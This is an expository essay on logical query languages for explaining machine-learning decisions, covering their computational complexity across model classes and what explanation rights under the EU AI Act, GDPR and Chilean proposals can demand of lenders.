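Arenas and colleagues restricted the quantifiers to keep evaluation manageable. In their core language, DT-FOIL, a quantifier that refers to the model ranges only over the nodes or accepting leaves of a decision tree. Each node stands for the partial instance defined by the path to it. A tree has far fewer nodes than there are partial instances, so every fixed DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time. But DT-FOIL cannot express minimum sufficient reasons unless P = NP, so they added unrestricted quantifiers that cannot alternate and an operator for minimisation.

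ExplAIner, published in July 2026, is no longer limited to trees because it replaces nodes and leaves with two predicates. AllPos(r) is true if the model accepts every completion of r, and AllNeg(r) is true if it refuses every completion. For the lender's rule, AllNeg(0,⊥,⊥) and AllPos(1,1,⊥) are true. The language has three layers.

Formulas in the **atomic layer** use only ⊆ and ⪯, so they compare partial instances without referring to the model. A fixed formula can be evaluated in polynomial time whatever quantifiers it contains, because the order of the features does not matter. For two partial instances, each feature shows one of nine patterns, such as "0 in one and undefined in the other", and the truth of the formula depends only on how many features show each pattern. Arenas and colleagues translate the formula into arithmetic on these counts.

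In the quantified layer, users combine atomic formulas with AllPos and AllNeg and can put "there exists" in front. "For all" may range only over partial instances with a single defined feature, of which there are only 2n for n features. If a computer can evaluate AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time, these queries are in NP, because it can check a proposed example quickly.

The **top layer** lets users negate and combine formulas from the quantified layer. This brings back the unrestricted "for all", since "every s fails" means "no s succeeds". Unrestricted quantifiers still cannot alternate, and that alternation is what made FOIL so hard.

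Under the same condition on AllPos and AllNeg, a fixed ExplAIner query needs a fixed number of SAT-solver calls, however large the model is. For example, to check a proposed minimum sufficient reason, the computer first tests directly whether it is sufficient, then uses one call to check whether a smaller sufficient reason exists. The theorem doesn't limit how long each call takes, so its practical value depends on solvers staying fast on these problems.

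The table gives some of the notions that ExplAIner can express, with the answers for the refused applicant.

| Notion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of values that guarantees the refusal? | {x1=0} |
| Necessary feature | Which values are in every sufficient reason? | None |
| Relevant feature | Which values are in at least one minimal sufficient reason? | All three |
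| Minimum change required | What is the smallest number of flips that reverses the decision? | Two |
| Maximum change allowed | What is the largest number of flips that leaves the decision the same? | Two |

The maximum change allowed is two because the applicant would still be refused after gaining collateral and a guarantor, but not after gaining income as well. Someone who asks "how far is this applicant from a different decision?" needs to specify whether they mean the minimum change required or the maximum change allowed.

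### Finding an explanation

Checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding one. For some ExplAIner queries, finding an answer takes more than a polynomial number of SAT-solver calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists think unlikely. The 2026 paper therefore also defines Opt-FOIL, a more restricted language in which a query combines a condition from the quantified layer with an order from the atomic layer that defines which answers are better.

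Suppose the condition is "r is a sufficient reason for (0,0,0)" and fewer features are better. The computer first uses the solver to check whether any answer exists. It then builds one feature by feature, checking each time whether the values chosen so far can still be part of an answer. Because it tries 0 first, the first answer it finds is (0,0,0). It then searches for strictly better answers and finds (0,0,⊥), then (0,⊥,⊥). Nothing better exists, so it stops with {x1=0}. Building each answer takes at most 2n solver calls. Arenas and colleagues prove that, for any order the atomic layer can express, the number of improvements is polynomial, so the total number of calls is too.

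Users can change either part of the query. After finding {x1=0}, they can ask for a minimal reason that excludes it and get {x2=0, x3=0}. They can also ask for a reason that two applicants share. If another applicant has collateral but no income or guarantor, {x1=0} explains both refusals. Users can also choose an order that ignores a particular feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations. In slides for a talk on this work, Arenas recommends thinking of explanation as an interactive process, and these follow-up queries show how that could work.

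### What the experiments tested

The 2021 prototype evaluated FOIL queries whose quantifiers are all "there exists" or all "for all", which take polynomial time on decision trees. Arenas and colleagues ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with 10 to 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. The queries took 0.213 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds on a basic personal computer.

They also built a more readable language on top of FOIL. It accepts named features and numerical thresholds, which the system converts into yes/no features. For example, a user can ask whether the model predicts good grades for any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home. They tested twenty handwritten queries on student data, using trees with up to 400 leaves, and each query took less than a second.

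The 2023 implementation is a better test of the main proposal because it uses SAT solvers and handles minimum reasons. It translates the query and the tree into one logical formula. To encode AllPos, for example, it marks every node that some completion can reach and requires that no marked node is a refusing leaf. Arenas and colleagues report running times on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

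This implementation covers all the queries in the 2023 paper but not the whole language. The general method for atomic formulas takes polynomial time, but its constant factor is too large for practical use, so the programmers had to encode each common relation separately. The 2026 paper has no implementation or experiments. It proves bounds for circuits and other models beyond decision trees, but the group has yet to test them in practice.

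### Neural networks

The bounds for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL require that AllPos and AllNeg can be evaluated in polynomial time. Decision trees meet this condition because one can discard the branches that contradict the partial instance and check the remaining leaves. Deterministic and decomposable circuits also meet it, as do some restricted kinds of logical formula. If only one of the predicates can be evaluated in polynomial time, the bounds still hold for queries that don't use the other.

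The condition almost certainly fails for neural networks in general, although this is an inference from two papers and the 2026 paper does not prove it. Anyone who could compute AllPos and AllNeg quickly could also check a sufficient reason quickly, by running the model on the applicant and then using the predicate that matches the decision. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this check is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, so the two predicates cannot both take polynomial time unless P = NP. The same reasoning applies to large ensembles of trees, for which the check is also coNP-complete. Perceptrons should meet the condition, because the lowest and highest totals that any completion can reach are easy to calculate.

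An ExplAIner query about a neural network still has an exact meaning, because the language is defined for any Boolean model, but the guarantee about SAT-solver calls does not apply. For minimum sufficient reasons, which are Sigma-2-complete on neural networks, even a polynomial number of calls is not enough under standard assumptions. A supplier who cites ExplAIner to support a claim about a neural network would need separate evidence that the computation is feasible for that network.

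*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (January 2026) belongs to a different line of research, on logics that query a network's weights directly. Such a logic can treat the network as a graph with a number on each connection, and a query might find neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. FOIL and ExplAIner refer only to the model's decisions, so they give the same answers for any two networks that always make the same decisions. Direct access to the weights does not avoid the hardness result, because the 2020 theorem already applies to algorithms that can read every weight. So unless P = NP, a logic whose queries all take polynomial time cannot express a check for sufficient reasons that works on every network.

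### Can people use the answers?

A formally correct answer can still be hard to use. In one example from the 2023 paper, a set of pixels is a minimum sufficient reason for a 500-leaf tree's decision that an image shows the digit 1. Arenas and colleagues write that this set "arguably" reveals that the tree detects a slanted white stripe surrounded by black. The stripe is a human interpretation of the pixels, and the formal guarantee does not cover it. In another example, flipping every pixel in an image of an 8 leaves the decision unchanged. That is a valid answer to the maximum change query, but it is useful mainly as a sign that the model does not recognise digits as people do.

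The experiments measured running time, not whether people understood the answers or chose suitable queries. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues wrote that interpretability is arguably the degree to which humans can understand machines' decisions, and they presented symbolic languages as a step closer to how people reason. They conceded that even simple questions can require long and complicated FOIL formulas, which is why they built the more readable language.

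Arenas leaves open how a system should present an explanation to users and how it can prove the explanation is trustworthy. He also notes that different users may need different levels of detail. The 2026 paper lists related future work, including giving users several alternative explanations and ranking them by more than one criterion.

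## Judging a legal or safety demand for transparency

Laws and safety policies often demand "transparency" or "an explanation" without defining either term precisely enough to compute an answer. Barceló appears to have taken no public position on AI regulation. The 2020 paper identified no foreseeable societal consequences. In his slides on uses of logic, such as verifying that models are correct, Barceló remarks that machine learning needs solid foundations before full deployment. This is an argument for research and proposes no legal rule. Two of his co-authors have written about law and policy, and the views below are theirs.

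### What his co-authors argue

Bernardo Subercaseaux, a co-author of the 2020 paper, wrote his master's thesis under Barceló and Jorge Pérez. In *Interpretabilidad de modelos de inteligencia artificial con garantías formales*, he describes Twitter's explanation that it showed a user a McDonald's advertisement because the user was between 18 and 49 and in the United States. He points out that not everyone in that group sees the advertisement, so other factors must play a part. Twitter's explanation was therefore not a sufficient reason in the formal sense.

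Subercaseaux's later essay, *Complicaciones y complejidades de convivir con decisiones tomadas por modelos de IA*, argues that interpretability and accuracy seem, for now, to be inherently opposed. Part of the argument is about model size. For example, a small neural network can perfectly decide whether an input with d yes/no features contains an even number of 1s. A decision tree has to test every feature on every path, so it needs 2^d leaves, or about a million for 20 features. A linear model cannot do the task even for two features. Neural networks can also represent long logical formulas compactly. This ability makes them hard to query, and the hardness results carry over to any other class of models that has it.

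The essay is partly a reply to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with added explanations. Rudin expects that many different models will come close to the best possible accuracy on a given problem, and that some of them are therefore likely to be interpretable. Subercaseaux answers that a large set of models need not contain an interpretable one. Similarly, he argues, most computer scientists are not persuaded that some algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time just because there are a huge number of possible algorithms. He also points to image recognition, where no one has matched deep networks with decision trees.

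Judging a loan application from a few dozen recorded facts has little in common with counting 1s or recognising images, so the essay gives little reason to expect a decision tree to be much less accurate for this task. A regulator could ask the lender to train such a tree on the same data and report the difference in accuracy.

Subercaseaux expects companies to choose whichever model is most profitable, unless regulation or some other incentive penalises uninterpretable ones. He cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as proof that such regulation is possible, but says he is not judging its quality. He also answers the objection that people cannot reliably explain their own decisions either. He argues that models should meet a higher standard because a biased hiring model could affect millions of applicants, while a biased interviewer affects a limited number.

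While Chile was preparing a new constitution, Pérez, who also co-authored the 2020 paper, wrote *Sistemas de toma de decisiones automatizadas* with the lawyer Catherine Muñoz and the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews. They wanted the constitution to include a right to transparency and information about automated decision systems, with ordinary laws setting the detailed standards. Voters rejected one draft constitution in 2022 and another in 2023.

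Their opening example is the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud, partly because an automated system treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. In such a blatant case, they write, outcomes and statistics are generally enough to prove discrimination, without detailed information about how the system works. Explanations matter more in subtle cases, such as when a job applicant meets every requirement and is still rejected.

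Muñoz and colleagues suggest that a system could be called interpretable if, for every input, the smallest change that would alter the output can be found in polynomial time. The 2020 results show that trees and linear models meet this definition, but neural networks as a class do not unless P = NP. Muñoz and colleagues describe the definition as very narrow and possibly useful only in some contexts. They also warn that people may mistake a counterfactual for a cause. Even if a bank would have approved an applicant had they been married, marital status was not necessarily the most important factor in the refusal. They conclude that legislation should define, at least conceptually, which kinds of explanation automated systems must provide.

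### What the law asks for

*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

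No explainability query covers the system's role, because whether loan officers follow the model's score or merely note it depends on how the lender organises its work. The closest query to the "main elements" is probably a sufficient reason, although a list of the highest SHAP scores would also fit the wording. If an officer made the final decision, a sufficient reason for the model's output explains only part of that decision.

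The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

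The same regulation limits how the Act applies to older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. No credit-scoring system can meet that condition before December 2027. Read literally, Article 86 therefore gives refused loan applicants no right they can enforce until then, and a private lender could avoid Article 86 for longer by leaving an older model unchanged. This is an inference from the wording, and a court could read the provisions differently. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

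Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a woman denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

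So a lender cannot meet this duty just by publishing its model's weights, even if the model is linear. The Court's suggestion is close to the minimum change required query, but easier to satisfy because the Court did not ask for the smallest change. A lender could answer by running the model on a few altered applications.

Chile's AI bill, which the government introduced in May 2024, lists transparency and explainability among its principles. These principles are so general that they could refer to any of the queries.

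The table shows what each reading of these demands would cost in the worst case.

| Demand | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the stated elements settled the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest elements that settled it | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
| Test one stated change to the data | One run | One run | One run |
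| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the cheapest change, if features differ in cost | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Reasons and remedies

A letter that gave "no steady income" as the reason for refusing the loan would be correct, but an applicant who then got a steady income and changed nothing else would be refused again.

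This can happen whenever a decision has more than one minimal sufficient reason. The features in a sufficient reason guarantee the decision by themselves, so reversing it requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Here that means changing income and either collateral or a guarantor. If a decision has only one minimal sufficient reason, changing any one of its features is enough, because every sufficient reason includes that feature.

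A rule that requires "the reason" for a decision therefore does not guarantee a remedy. If lawmakers want people to know what to do next, they should require the explanation to identify a change that would reverse the decision. If they want people to know what the decision was based on, they should require a sufficient reason, and perhaps all the minimal ones, although there can be very many.

The minimum change required also does not reflect that getting a guarantor may be much easier than acquiring collateral. If each feature is weighted by how hard it is to change, finding the easiest remedy becomes NP-complete for linear models, while trees still allow an efficient algorithm, as Subercaseaux reports. Simply ranking the features no longer works for linear models, because the lender has to find the easiest combination of changes that raises the total far enough, a form of the knapsack problem.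 Linear models therefore lose their advantage on the question a refused applicant is most likely to ask. Excluding features that nobody can change, such as age, does not cause this difficulty.

### Checking and certifying

If the lender claims that an income and a guarantor would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once on (1,0,1), whether the model is a tree or a large neural network. The applicant does not need to see the weights, as long as the lender or an auditor runs the model on request.

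A claim that certain factors settled the decision is harder to confirm. Suppose a neural network uses 100 yes/no features and the lender states that five of them guaranteed the refusal. Trying every combination of the other 95 would take 2^95 runs, or about 4 × 10^28. A faster method may work on a particular network, but checking such claims for neural networks in general is coNP-complete. A supplier who makes this claim about a network should be able to name the software that verified it and say whether the verification covered every combination of the remaining features.

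A single run of the model disproves the claim if the input shares the five values and gets an approval. An applicant could find such an input in the lender's past decisions, if the same model made them. A rule that gives auditors access to those records, or lets them submit test cases, makes false reasons much easier to expose.

The claim that a remedy is the *smallest* possible one lies between these two cases. An auditor needs 5,050 runs to confirm that no change to one or two of the 100 features would reverse the decision, and about two trillion to rule out every change to nine or fewer. An auditor can therefore prove that a short remedy is the smallest for any model that takes little compute to run, but the number of runs rises quickly with the length of the remedy.

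Some checks for discrimination also take little computation. Muñoz and colleagues propose requiring that changing only protected features, such as gender or race, never changes the outcome. For one decision and three yes/no protected features, there are only seven alternatives to try, whatever the model. Like the FOIL query for bias, this check misses stand-ins for protected features, and passing it for one applicant does not show that the model would pass for others.

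A decision is biased, meaning that changing a protected feature could reverse it, exactly when *every* sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Otherwise, some unprotected features settle the decision on their own. Subercaseaux writes that a decision is biased exactly when *some* minimal sufficient reason contains a protected feature, but the loan example contradicts this. If having collateral were a protected feature, it would appear in the minimal reason {x2=0, x3=0}, yet changing it alone would not reverse the refusal.

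### Do people need logical reasons at all?

A lawyer could object that this analysis misses the purpose of the law, which is to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it, and that most people have no use for a minimum set of features. An applicant may want to argue that the lender's records are wrong, or that it had no right to consider a guarantor. A proof that "no guarantor" helped to settle the decision does not address either complaint. Muñoz and colleagues make a similar point when they ask for precise explanations without technical jargon and include the political choices behind a system in their idea of transparency.

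The objection is right that a sufficient reason cannot justify a decision. But an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false, and people cannot effectively contest a decision using a false account of it. Subercaseaux reproduces an example from Rudin in which heat maps highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly support a classification. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical, so although they are easy to read, they do not show why the model would choose one answer over the other.

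An exact query gives the lender's plain-language letter a testable meaning. The lender can write "we refused you because you have no steady income", and the rule can define this to mean that no applicant without a steady income would have been approved. The applicant doesn't need to see the formula, but an auditor can use it to look for an exception. The applicant can still dispute the records or the lawfulness of the criterion. If the records are wrong, running the system once with the corrected data shows whether the error changed the outcome.

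### Claims about large models

The results of Barceló and his co-authors apply less directly to safety claims about large language models. Their theorems on explanation mostly concern single decisions of Boolean models, whereas a language model produces text of varying length, and its developers usually want to understand its behaviour across many situations.

One could use a language model as a Boolean classifier by giving it a fixed form with n yes/no entries, asking for a yes or no, and removing randomness from its answer. Sufficient reasons and minimum changes would then have an exact meaning. The hardness results would probably apply to such models as a class, because language models contain layers of the same kind as ordinary neural networks, but this is an inference. Even if the results do apply, they would not show that any particular language model is impossible to understand or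 that any existing method of understanding one is reliable.

Barceló has also studied which sets of strings a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can recognise if its weights are chosen suitably. In the simplest version he considers, each position in the text takes information from exactly one position at each attention step. According to Barceló's slides, this version can recognise every regular language in AC0, a class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. If each position can instead average over several equally good matches, the transformer can also determine whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. These results establish what an architecture can compute, but not what a trained model has learned or why it gave a particular answer.

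Work on circuit discovery is closer to current safety research. A circuit is a part of a neural network that accounts for some behaviour, and researchers look for circuits to explain how the network works inside. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search for multilayer perceptrons. They found that many are intractable, often even when features of the network or the circuit are small, and that many are also hard to approximate. Some more modest searches are tractable and still give useful information.

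This extends the concern about hardness from explanations of decisions to explanations of a network's internal workings. It has the same limits, since it covers worst cases and models that are not transformers. A developer who claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour should state whether it is the smallest one, one with no removable parts, or only one that reproduced the behaviour on the inputs tested. Some of these claims can take much more work to support than others.

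Many safety claims have the same logical form as a sufficient reason. "The model refuses to help with weapons, however the user words the request" means that one property of the input determines the outcome, whatever the rest contains. A single successful request would disprove this claim, even after many failed attempts. If the model refuses 3,000 randomly chosen weapons requests, we can say with 95% confidence that it helps with fewer than about 0.1% of requests of that kind. That is useful evidence about ordinary use, but much less assurance against someone deliberately searching for an exception.
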